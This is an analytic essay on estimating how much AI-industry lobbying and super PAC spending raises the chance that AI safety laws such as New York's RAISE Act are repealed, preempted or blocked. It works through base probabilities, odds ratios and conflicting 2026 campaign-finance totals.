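# Estimating How Much Industry Opposition Spending Raises the Chance That AI Safety Rules Are Repealed or Blocked

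## What has to be estimated, and why the spending total does not answer it

AI safety laws require the companies that build the most capable AI systems to do things like publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. Companies that object can pay lobbyists, finance election campaigns and buy advertising, and they would not have spent some of that money if nobody had pushed for the law. Advocates therefore have to weigh the risk that campaigning for a law will bring in money that helps opponents repeal it or block the next one. Economists and political scientists have studied money in politics for decades, and their findings can be used to convert extra spending into a rough change in the probability of repeal or blocking, though the findings differ widely.

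New York's legislature, for example, passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December and signed amendments to it in March 2026, according to a legal alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. From 1 January 2027, the law will require developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, among other duties. In August 2025, while the bill awaited signature, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It had spent more than $24 million on primary races by the end of June 2026, according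 to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). It spent about $10 million more in the general election, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Suppose someone who campaigned for the RAISE Act sees those sums and asks how much of the law's expected value they remove.

### The quantity to estimate

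The answer rests on a difference between two probabilities:

Δ = P(E | S₀ + I) − P(E | S₀)

- E is the event the advocate fears, within a stated period: for example, that the law is gone within five years.
- S₀ is what opponents would have spent on politics in that period without the rule or the campaign for it.
- I is the induced spending, the opposition spending that would not have happened without the rule or the campaign.
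- P(E | S₀), or P₀ for short, is the base probability: the chance of the event without the induced spending.
- P(E | S₀ + I), or P₁, is the chance of the event with it.
- Δ is the change in percentage points.

Both probabilities assume that the rule exists or has been proposed, and that only the opponents' money differs at the start. P₁ includes whatever the extra money sets off, including counter-spending by the rule's supporters, which can be large. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, the state assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress in 2026. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from the AI developer Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him, by Stan's figures.

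The vertical bar means "if opponents were to spend this much", which differs from "given that we see them spending this much". The difference matters because companies may spend most against laws that already look vulnerable. Laws that draw heavy spending would then be repealed or blocked more often even if the spending had no effect.

E can be either reversal or blocking. An enacted rule is reversed if it is repealed, preempted (overridden by a higher level of government), struck down in court, or delayed so that it has no effect. Blocking means preventing a proposed rule from being enacted. For New York's RAISE Act, preemption is the most visible route to reversal. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), from the law firm DWT, describes the New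 York and California laws as possible prime targets. A Republican and a Democrat in Congress have drafted a bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

If the law is worth V when it lasts the whole period, and reversal destroys all of that value, its expected value is (1 − P₀)V without the induced spending and (1 − P₁)V with it. The spending therefore removes a share Δ/(1 − P₀) of the law's expected value. For example, if the spending raised the probability of reversal from 20% to 25%, the law would lose 5/80 of its expected value, or about 6%. This calculation overstates the loss somewhat, because a reversal late in the period would destroy less than V.

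Dilution, which means weakening a rule by amendment, narrow implementation or poor enforcement while it stays in force, has to be estimated separately. If a given amendment would halve the value of a law, then a ten-point rise in the chance of that amendment reduces the law's expected value about as much as a five-point rise in the chance of reversal.

Nobody observes both P₀ and P₁ for the same law. In *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a review of the economics literature, Bombardini and Trebbi (2019) describe the "crux" of the field as the policy that would have resulted without a firm's influence. They add that firms often lobby to stop a change, and when they succeed, the law does not discernibly change. A researcher who counts only visible policy changes will miss most successful blocking.

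### What each kind of spending can lawfully buy

Lobbying is paying people to argue a case to officials and their staff, through meetings, research and suggested wording for bills. US federal law does not limit lobbying spending but requires quarterly reports that name the client, the amount, the issues and the specific bills. Reported federal lobbying spending was $3 billion to $3.5 billion a year in the decade before Bombardini and Trebbi's paper. Paying an official for a vote is bribery, but a company may legally pay for much of the information the official receives.

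Campaign contributions go to the candidate, and the law limits them tightly. A corporation may not give to a federal candidate (Caplin & Drysdale, *2025-2026 Federal Contribution Limits*). Companies get around this in part by sponsoring a political action committee, or PAC, which collects voluntary gifts from executives, shareholders and staff. A PAC that has not qualified for the higher "multicandidate" limit may give a candidate $3,500 per election. PAC gifts to candidates totaled $200 million to $250 million a year in the period that Bombardini and Trebbi cover, less than a tenth of lobbying spending. These gifts may earn goodwill and perhaps make it easier to get a meeting.

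Independent election spending has no such limits. Super PACs may accept unlimited sums, including from corporations, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026*. The money buys advertisements and other appeals to voters for or against a candidate. It can change who holds a seat, and it can also make sitting politicians afraid of becoming the next target.

Some political money fits none of these categories. In late 2025 Leading the Future began a $10 million campaign to press Washington for a uniform national approach to AI, according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*. Such ads promote a policy without asking anyone to vote for a candidate. Some nonprofits can pay for them without disclosing their donors, so public records understate the total by an unknown amount.

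The category of spending matters because each kind affects laws in a different way. Members of Congress do not vote on whether New York repeals its own statute, so the money spent against Bores in his congressional race can threaten the RAISE Act mainly through federal preemption. To do that, it must first change who wins the seat or how other members behave. Paying a lobbyist to work on a preemption bill influences the outcome more directly. An effect that researchers measured for lobbying dollars therefore cannot be applied to super PAC dollars without further argument.

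### Defenders, challengers and status quo bias

Status quo bias is the tendency of political systems to leave existing policy in place. A bill usually has to survive committees, two chambers and an executive's signature, and its opponents need to stop it at only one of these steps. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) found the bias to be very strong across 98 lobbying issues in Washington. It favours the defender, the side that wants current policy kept, over the challenger, the side that wants it changed.

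While an AI safety rule is only a proposal, its industry opponents are defending the status quo, so they can win by delay. Once the rule is law, they become the challengers and have to assemble a majority or win a court case to get rid of it. The roles switched in New York when Hochul signed the state's rule in December 2025. Events in Congress just before and since then fit this pattern. The news site NOTUS reported that a push to limit state AI laws failed twice in 2025 because of bipartisan opposition, and CNBC wrote in July 2026 that Republicans had tried and failed several times.

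A million dollars therefore probably raises the chance of blocking a rule more than the chance of repealing one. Blocking and repeal need separate base probabilities, and an estimate based on fights over new bills will probably overstate the risk that an enacted law is repealed.

This protection is incomplete. A judge can suspend a law without any vote in a legislature. When a law reaches its expiry date, its supporters need a majority to renew it. Congress can also put preemption in a larger bill that it wants for other reasons. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws is "going to be the foundation of anything we do" on AI. If Congress is determined to pass some federal AI law, the defenders of state laws lose much of the benefit of inertia.

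### Odds and odds ratios

Studies of political influence often express their results in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, so a 20% chance of reversal is odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. An odds ratio compares the odds in two situations. If extra spending multiplies the odds of reversal by 1.5, the new odds are 0.375, and the new probability is 0.375/1.375, or about 27%. In general, with r for the odds ratio:

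P₁ = rP₀ / (1 − P₀ + rP₀)

An odds ratio of 1.5 does not mean that the probability rises by half, and the same ratio produces different changes from different starting points:

| Base probability P₀ | Probability at odds ratio 1.5 | Change Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 27.3% | 7.3 points |
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 points |
| 80% | 85.7% | 5.7 points |

Spending that has a fixed effect on the odds changes the probability most in close contests and very little where the outcome is nearly settled. An accurate estimate of Δ therefore requires an accurate base probability.

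### Two mistakes about the total

A large spending total does not prove that AI safety rules are in danger. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, but that total combines opponents of strict regulation with its supporters, and in the Bores race the supporters spent more. Much of the money also went to races where it could change little. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) found from federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

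Win rates are no better a guide, because they include victories by candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network and a model for the AI groups, advertised victories in 86 of the 93 races it entered. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

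Defeating a law's author may not weaken the law. *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026) reports that Bores lost his primary to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supports a moratorium on building data centres. Bores's defeat therefore did not replace a supporter of AI safety law with an opponent. The article adds that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, so the attack may have made him better known.

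The opposite mistake is to conclude that a law is safe because money rarely decides political outcomes. Spending can have an average effect near zero across many issues and still have a large effect on a few. By one estimate, lobbying lowered the 2009 Waxman-Markey climate bill's chance of enactment by 13 percentage points. A small Δ can also matter if the law is valuable enough.

A law can also survive in a weakened form. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, its sponsors celebrated a victory over technology firms that had spent millions "to kill or water down its safety requirements" (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). But she had already secured changes that weakened the reporting requirements and reduced the penalties, and Leading the Future came to support the final version. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, connects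 the changes to industry pressure. Hochul said the original bill lacked "adequate specificity" (quoted by DWT), so it is uncertain how much of the weakening the industry's money caused. Even so, a tally of repealed laws would wrongly record no loss in New York.

To estimate Δ, the analyst first defines the event and the period, then estimates P₀, the probability of the event without the induced spending. The analyst next estimates the induced spending, excluding what companies would have spent anyway, and chooses an effect size from research on comparable contests, corrected for known biases. Election money needs an extra conversion because it affects laws only through the people who hold office. Combining these estimates gives P₁, the probability with the induced spending. Δ is P₁ minus P₀, with a range that reflects the uncertainty at each step.

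## Defining the reversal and setting its probability without the extra money

In May 2024 Colorado enacted one of the first comprehensive state AI laws in the United States. The law addressed discrimination by automated systems rather than catastrophic accidents, but it met the same kind of industry opposition as AI safety laws. Two years later, before any of its duties had taken effect, the legislature replaced it. The new act "repeals and reenacts" the old provisions (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

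People could reasonably disagree about whether that was a reversal. The replacement drops the original law's risk-management and impact-assessment requirements but keeps duties to notify and explain, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Someone who valued the law for its impact assessments would see a reversal, but someone who mainly wanted consumers to be told about automated decisions might not. An analyst can avoid this ambiguity by defining the event by a particular duty instead of a statute's title.

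### Stating the event

The statement should name the duty, the routes by which it could end and the period, precisely enough that two people checking in 2032 would agree on the answer. For New York's RAISE Act it could read:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours stops binding developers for at least twelve months in a row, and no comparable federal duty replaces it. This happens because the legislature repeals the duty, Congress overrides it, a court blocks it, or officials postpone it or decline to enforce it.

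The twelve-month threshold excludes short court pauses. The last clause is needed because a federal law could override New York's duty but impose much the same duty nationwide, in which case little would be lost. An amendment extending the deadline from 72 hours to two weeks would count as dilution rather than reversal.

Whether a delay counts as a reversal can depend on the date the analyst chooses. Most of the duties for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act were due to start in August 2026, with others following a year later. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for the rest. An analyst who had asked whether the duties would apply by the end of 2026 would record a reversal, while one who had asked about the end of 2028 would not, unless the EU postpones them again.

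### The routes to reversal, and who has to agree

**Repeal by the same legislature** takes a majority in both chambers and the governor's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Many of the people who passed the law are usually still in office, so repeal generally requires some of them to change their minds. They did so quickly in Colorado, where the replacement bill appeared on 1 May 2026, passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and became law on 14 May. But Governor Jared Polis had called for amendments to the original law on the day he signed it, and later formed a working group to draft them. Colorado is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to laws with firm support.

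**A weakening amendment** needs the same votes but is easier to pass because supporters may accept it to save the rest of the law. Governor Hochul obtained her changes to the RAISE Act this way.

**A delayed start** is also an amendment, and it is often easy to agree on because it leaves the law's content unchanged. In the EU, a delay needs approval from the European Parliament and a qualified majority of national governments. A delay can also give lawmakers time to reverse the law in another way. Colorado first moved its law's start from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Without that delay, the law would have been in force for three months when the legislature replaced it.

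**Federal preemption** by statute requires approval from the House, the Senate and the president. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Budget bills need only a simple majority, but Senate rules restrict them to budgetary matters. Supporters of preemption tried the budget route in 2025, when the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws inside a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

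The main federal attempts since then have come from the executive branch, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. President Trump's order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a draft statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can preempt state law. These measures can pressure states, but they remove a duty under state law only if a court accepts the legal argument or the state gives in.

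Congress could still preempt state AI safety laws. A draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would have preempted state laws on model development for three years and required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Their FRONTIER Act would bar new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state safety laws. In November, however, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. A duty like New York's could therefore fall, survive or become redundant, depending on the exact wording of the federal law.

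Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), while a Republican president keeps the veto. Federal preemption that removes state duties without replacing them now looks less likely before 2029. A federal standard that both parties can accept may have become more likely.

**A court ruling** needs the fewest people. One federal judge can suspend a law while a case proceeds, although a permanent ruling has to survive appeals. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over a Minnesota law against apps that produce fake nude images of real people. In September 2026 the judge declined to suspend the law, so the state may enforce it while the case proceeds, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that the judge relied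 mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm. The decision, which xAI has appealed, is therefore weak evidence about whether the company's free-speech argument will succeed.

**Non-enforcement** can depend on a single official. xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit, its first intervention in a case against a state AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Colorado's attorney general then agreed with xAI and the department to ask for a pause. The resulting order shields companies from penalties for anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). No judge had decided whether the law was constitutional. The order also covers any replacement passed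 in the same session, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended in October.

New York's officials are preparing to enforce their law. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Developers can already register with the state, and violations will carry fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). But the state's new AI oversight office is still small, and made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). A future governor could weaken the law just by leaving that office short of staff.

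### How long enacted policies last

AI laws are too new to have a long record, so it helps to start with how other laws have fared. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 state policies that American voters had decided in close referendums since 1900.

Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, comparing referendums that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage. Comparing all policies that passed with all those that failed would be misleading, because popular policies are more likely both to pass and to last. But a measure that won 50.5% of the vote had about as much support as one that won 49.5%, and a slightly different turnout could have swapped the results. If the narrow winners and narrow losers then have different histories, the vote itself is the likely cause.

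Passing a policy by referendum raised its chance of being in effect 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in effect. Just under 40% of those that narrowly failed were also in effect, because voters or legislators had adopted them later.

The relevant figure for reversal is the share of winners no longer in place, which is a little over 20% in a hundred years. The 40 points are the gap between the percentages of winners and losers in place, so neither 40% nor the remaining 60% is a repeal rate. The gap would be the same if 95% of winners and 55% of losers were in place, but only a quarter as many winners would be gone.

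That figure includes policies that legislators repealed as obsolete. It also counts a policy as surviving if some version of it remains, so it misses most dilution and might well count Colorado's replacement law as survival.

The size of a policy's effects did not predict how long it lasted, and the pattern was similar across topics and political leanings. Policies were less persistent if they directly affected more people, if newspapers had covered them heavily before the vote, or if they were likely to attract more interest afterwards. Freitas-Groff thinks policies last because attention usually fades after a vote and nobody reopens the question. That is less reassuring for AI rules, since public and commercial interest in AI is still growing. However, the differences in the study were modest and do not suggest that a prominent law is likely to be reversed within a few years.

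Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of state laws, acts of Congress and foreign referendums. For taxes and congressional bills, where there is more room to bargain, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form. AI safety laws also leave plenty of room to bargain, over revenue thresholds, deadlines and fines. Some states restrict their legislatures from changing what voters have approved, but a statute like the RAISE Act has no such protection. The referendum record may therefore somewhat understate the risk of repeal.

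### Converting between yearly and cumulative rates

A reversal rate over a century has to be converted before it can inform a five-year estimate. If h is the probability that a law falls in any one year, given that it has survived so far, and P is the probability that it falls within T years, then

P = 1 − (1 − h)^T  and  h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A law with a 5% yearly risk of reversal has a 95% chance of surviving each year and a 0.95⁵, or about 77%, chance of surviving five years. Its five-year risk is therefore about 23%, slightly less than the 25% given by adding the yearly risks.

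| Yearly risk | Risk over 5 years | Risk over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 18.3% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 65.1% |

A 20% risk over five years is equivalent to a 4.4% risk each year. Dividing by five gives 4%, which is close enough here, but the error grows with the probability. A 60% risk over five years is equivalent to 16.7% a year, while dividing by five gives 12%.

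In the referendum study, a 20% loss over a century works out to about 0.2% a year, or 1.1% over five years. That assumes a constant rate, but laws may be most vulnerable when they are new. If all the losses had come at an even pace in the first twenty years, the yearly risk would have been 1.1% and the five-year risk about 5%. So 1% to 5% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that an ordinary law is repealed within five years.

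Political risk is rarely constant, so an analyst can give each year its own rate and multiply the yearly chances of survival. Preemption might become easier, for example, when a new president and Congress take office in January 2029. If the risk is 3% a year in 2027 and 2028, 7% in 2029, and 5% a year in 2030 and 2031, the chance of survival is 0.97² × 0.93 × 0.95², or 79%, and the five-year risk is 21%.

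### A starting range from the record of AI rules

California's first attempt at an AI safety law, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 but failed because one person, Governor Gavin Newsom, vetoed it that September. The bill would have required the developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on transparency and incident reporting and has been in force since January 2026.

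Whether the industry blocked an AI safety law in California therefore depends on the period considered and on how much the weaker law is worth. The same is true of any proposed rule. Outside AI, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) found in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* that towns where a land-conservation measure narrowly failed later held about 0.5 more such votes than towns where one narrowly passed. Kang's study of energy lobbying, by contrast, found that failed policies rarely return successfully in Congress. So the base probability of blocking a bill in one session can be much higher than the probability of keeping its contents out of law for five years.

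Illinois followed California and New York in July 2026 with a law requiring outside safety audits. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the bill (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Their support suggests that a campaign to repeal these laws would divide the industry. Other states also kept regulating AI despite Trump's order (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead*).

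None of the three frontier safety laws listed in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) has been reversed, but by early December 2026 they had been in existence for a combined total of only about two and a half years. Even if the yearly risk of reversal were 20%, there would be a 57% chance of seeing no reversals in that time (0.8^2.5). Adding Colorado's original law, which lasted two years, gives one reversal in four and a half years, or 22% a year, and a five-year risk of about 70%. The five-year estimate is therefore zero without Colorado's law and about 70% with it. Counting past reversals is of little use here, and it is better to judge each route to reversal separately.

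For the RAISE Act duty defined above, these are reasonable starting values. They are judgments informed by the record, not measurements.

| Route | Range over five years | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal by New York's legislature | 1–5% | 2% |
| Federal preemption without a comparable duty | 5–20% | 10% |
| Court ruling | 3–10% | 5% |
| Delay or non-enforcement for a year or more | 2–8% | 4% |

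The range for repeal comes from the referendum study. Colorado's experience is a reason to raise the estimate, and New York's preparations to enforce its law are a reason to lower it. Preemption gets the highest values, even though it has failed repeatedly, because the leading bill covers incident reporting and two more congressional elections fall before the end of 2030. The court range reflects an active federal task force and the small number of rulings on the central legal questions. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggests that the government may turn to litigation because preemption through legislation has not worked. Delay or non-enforcement would probably require New York officials, who are now setting up enforcement of the law, to change their minds.

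If the routes are roughly independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the product of the chances that each fails. With the central values, that is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.96), or about 20%. It is 11% with every value at its low end and 37% with every value at its high end. The routes are not fully independent, since a hostile federal government would make both preemption and lawsuits more likely. If the values in the table are held fixed, this correlation makes the combined figure somewhat too high.

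### Removing the money that is already in the record

The 20% is not yet P₀ because opponents of AI rules were already spending heavily while these events took place, and some of that spending was a response to the rules themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine traces Colorado's rewrite partly to "extensive pushback by industry" and to xAI's lawsuit. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* also describes several years of negotiation in which technology companies warned that the law would drive business away. Colorado therefore shows what can happen with the induced spending, so an analyst who raised P₀ because of Colorado and then raised it again for industry spending would count the same spending twice.

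One correction is to work backwards with an odds ratio. Let P_obs be the probability estimated from the record, and r the factor by which the induced spending behind that record multiplied the odds of reversal. Then

P₀ = P_obs / (P_obs + r(1 − P_obs))

Suppose r is 1.5, a value chosen only for illustration. An observed probability of 20% then implies a base probability of 0.20/(0.20 + 1.5 × 0.80), or 14.3%. If opponents keep spending at the same level, P₁ is the observed 20%, and the money adds 5.7 percentage points. An analyst who treated 20% as the base would calculate a P₁ of 27.3% and an increase of 7.3 points, overstating the effect of the money by more than a quarter and the total risk by more than a third.

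With r at 1.5, the full range of 11% to 37% becomes roughly 7% to 28%. The result depends on r, which the research on lobbying is supposed to supply. P₀ stays at 20% if the money had no effect (r = 1) and falls to 11% if it doubled the odds (r = 2). The analyst should therefore use the same r here as in the later step that adds the spending back, and any change to r should apply to both steps. Supporters of the rules were also spending, so r has to represent the net effect after their response.

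The correction can differ by route. Lobbying and election money can affect votes in Congress and in Albany, but it has less influence on a judge. Leaving the court route at 5% and correcting the other three gives a base probability of 15% instead of 14%. An analyst who counts the money companies spend on lawsuits as induced spending should correct the court route too.

For an advocate deciding in 2027 whether to campaign for another state's law, the observed record is a fair starting point for P₀ without correction. Whatever the advocate decides, companies will still do much of the spending that earlier laws provoked, so that spending belongs in S₀. Only the further money that the new campaign would bring in counts as induced. An advocate who looks back and asks how much the RAISE Act campaign raised the chance of reversal has to remove from the record the money that campaign provoked. The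 two advocates could therefore correctly use different base probabilities for the same law.

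## Measuring how much opposition spending the rule caused

Public records show most of what Leading the Future spent on elections in 2026. They cannot show what it would have spent if New York had never passed the RAISE Act. To estimate the induced spending, the analyst takes the opponents' total, subtracts what they would have spent if there were no AI safety rules at all, and divides the rest among the rules and campaigns that provoked it:

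I = a(S − B)

- S is what opponents actually spent in the period.
- B is what they would have spent with no AI safety rules, and no campaigns for any.
- a is the share of the remainder that one rule or campaign caused.

S₀, the spending that would have happened without this rule, is then S − I. It is larger than B because it includes spending that other rules caused.

B is certainly above zero, because technology companies also care about taxes, chip exports, government contracts and data centres. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, a tally of federal filings, lists $2.4 million in donations from AI and technology companies' own PACs in the 2026 election cycle, mostly from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Those companies ran PACs long before anyone proposed an AI safety law.

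A simple comparison of spending before and after a law underestimates B. Leading the Future did not exist before the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, so its earlier spending was zero. But AI companies were growing quickly, and the crypto industry had already shown how to run a network like it. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), the industry began spending heavily in late 2024, at first to win over the incoming Trump administration. It might well have turned to Congress next even without the RAISE Act.

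### What lobbying reports leave out

Federal lobbying reports list the bills a client lobbied on, but not how much of the quarter's total went to each bill or whether the client supported or opposed it.

Suppose a company reports $1 million in lobbying spending and lists ten bills, one of which would preempt state AI laws. It could have spent anywhere from almost nothing to almost the whole million on that bill. An even split gives $100,000, but lobbying is rarely even. *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons* (Baumgartner and Leech, 2001) examined a random sample of 137 issues from about 19,000 federal reports filed for the second half of 1996. The 5% of issues with the most lobbying attracted more than 45% of the total, and the half with the least attracted less than 3%. The study counted groups and reports rather than dollars, but the pattern suggests that a prominent preemption bill takes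 much more than a tenth of the company's effort and an obscure one much less.

An analyst can also compare the company's totals before and after the bill appeared. This works best for a company with few other interests in Washington. A company the size of Google has many, so its total could change for reasons unrelated to the bill.

The company's position has to be found elsewhere, such as in letters, testimony or press statements. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed Illinois's audit law, so a lobbying report that named that bill could have come from a supporter. Adding up the spending of every company that listed a bill would combine supporters' and opponents' spending.

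Federal reports also cover only federal lobbying, so a researcher would have to use New York's filings to trace money spent in Albany to weaken the RAISE Act.

### Advertising, lawsuits and undisclosed donors

The federal disclosure law covers direct contact with officials. Baumgartner and Leech explain that groups do not have to report grassroots campaigns, advertising, litigation, testimony at hearings or comments on proposed regulations. The law therefore does not require disclosure of xAI's lawsuit against Colorado or Leading the Future's $10 million advertising campaign for a national AI policy. More business spending than nonprofit spending probably goes unreported as a result, since an earlier survey by Leech found that businesses used paid media considerably more often than nonprofits.

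Nonprofits create another gap. Leading the Future's affiliate Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology money in politics. Innovation Council Action, which is backed by the White House adviser David Sacks, is the same legal type of nonprofit and files different reports from a super PAC, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) notes. Federal records usually include what such a group spends on advertisements for or against a candidate, but not its donors. They may include neither when the advertisements are about a policy.

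Hidden recipients also make the spending harder to measure. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

Disclosure of funding on the safety side has gaps too. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to the Public First super PACs, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the real source of the super PACs' first $3.48 million was still undisclosed.

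An analyst cannot determine the exact amount of this hidden money. An announced budget, like the one for the $10 million campaign, can fill part of the gap if the analyst labels it as an announcement and keeps it separate from the recorded spending.

### Why the 2026 totals disagree

Counts of AI election money in 2026 range from about $60 million to more than $500 million. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, gives a total of $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from industry-aligned super PACs and $44.4 million from safety and populist groups. The populist groups want to make AI companies' money a liability for the candidates who receive it.

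The larger figures mostly count something other than opposition spending alone. Campaign Legal Center added up donations instead of spending. Tech Oversight's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) gives separate totals for money raised and money spent. White counted crypto and AI super PACs together, and White's *Tech Influence Watch* also includes donations from people in both industries to any candidate or committee.

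| Count | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gage, 6 November | $72.3M spent | AI super PACs on both sides, federal races only |
| PaidForPolitics, 11 November | $62.8M spent | The Leading the Future and Public First networks |
| White, 13 November | $250M spent | Crypto and AI super PACs |
| Campaign Legal Center, 29 September | Over $180M given | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors on both sides, including gifts to groups that hide their donors |
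| Tech Oversight, 12 June | Over $237M raised, over $54M spent | 17 PACs |
| White's tracker, October | $526.6M given | Gifts from crypto and AI companies and people to candidates and PACs |

Crypto groups account for $170 million of the $250 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. The race-by-race list in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) shows that the $80 million includes spending by both AI camps and by Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group.

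The gap between $72.3 million and $80 million may exist because Gage's total for the industry leaves out money spent against candidates. PaidForPolitics puts the industry side at $36.0 million, made up of $27.9 million for candidates and $8.2 million against them (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding). Gage's total is also $27.9 million, and its source, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, lists supporting and opposing money separately. Adding $8.2 million to $72.3 million gives $80.5 million, close to White's remainder. This is an inference from matching numbers, and nobody has confirmed it.

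PaidForPolitics in turn leaves out Building the Future, a newer super PAC in the Leading the Future network. Building the Future spent $2.5 million, according to Transformer's tracker, all supporting Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. Including that money brings the network's spending to about $38.5 million. Alliance for a Better Future spent roughly another $2 million on Senate races, but the worked example below excludes that spending because it came from a different organisation.

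Federal totals also exclude spending on state races, which matters if the concern is that a state legislature will repeal the rule. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) reports that both sides were trying to influence some of those races. In March, *AI PAC Independent Expenditures*, a tracker that includes state filings, attributed $1.6 million of its $15.9 million total to a network linked to Meta.

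#### Money raised and money spent

The counts of money spent agree fairly well. In June, Tech Oversight reported over $54 million, and in August, after most of the big primaries, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* reported $55.5 million. Their totals for money raised differ much more, at over $237 million and $107 million respectively.

Leading the Future shows how far announced money can differ from actual spending. It launched as a $100 million network (Fortune 2025), but by the end of 2025 its main super PAC had received $50.3 million and spent $11.0 million, according to its Federal Election Commission filing (Leading the Future 2026). In February the network announced it had raised more than $125 million (Axios, *The AI influence network's power players*, 2026). Announced money does not always arrive, however. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff he had no plans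 to make a second $25 million gift (Stan, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, 2026). The super PAC then reported no new donations for the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026).

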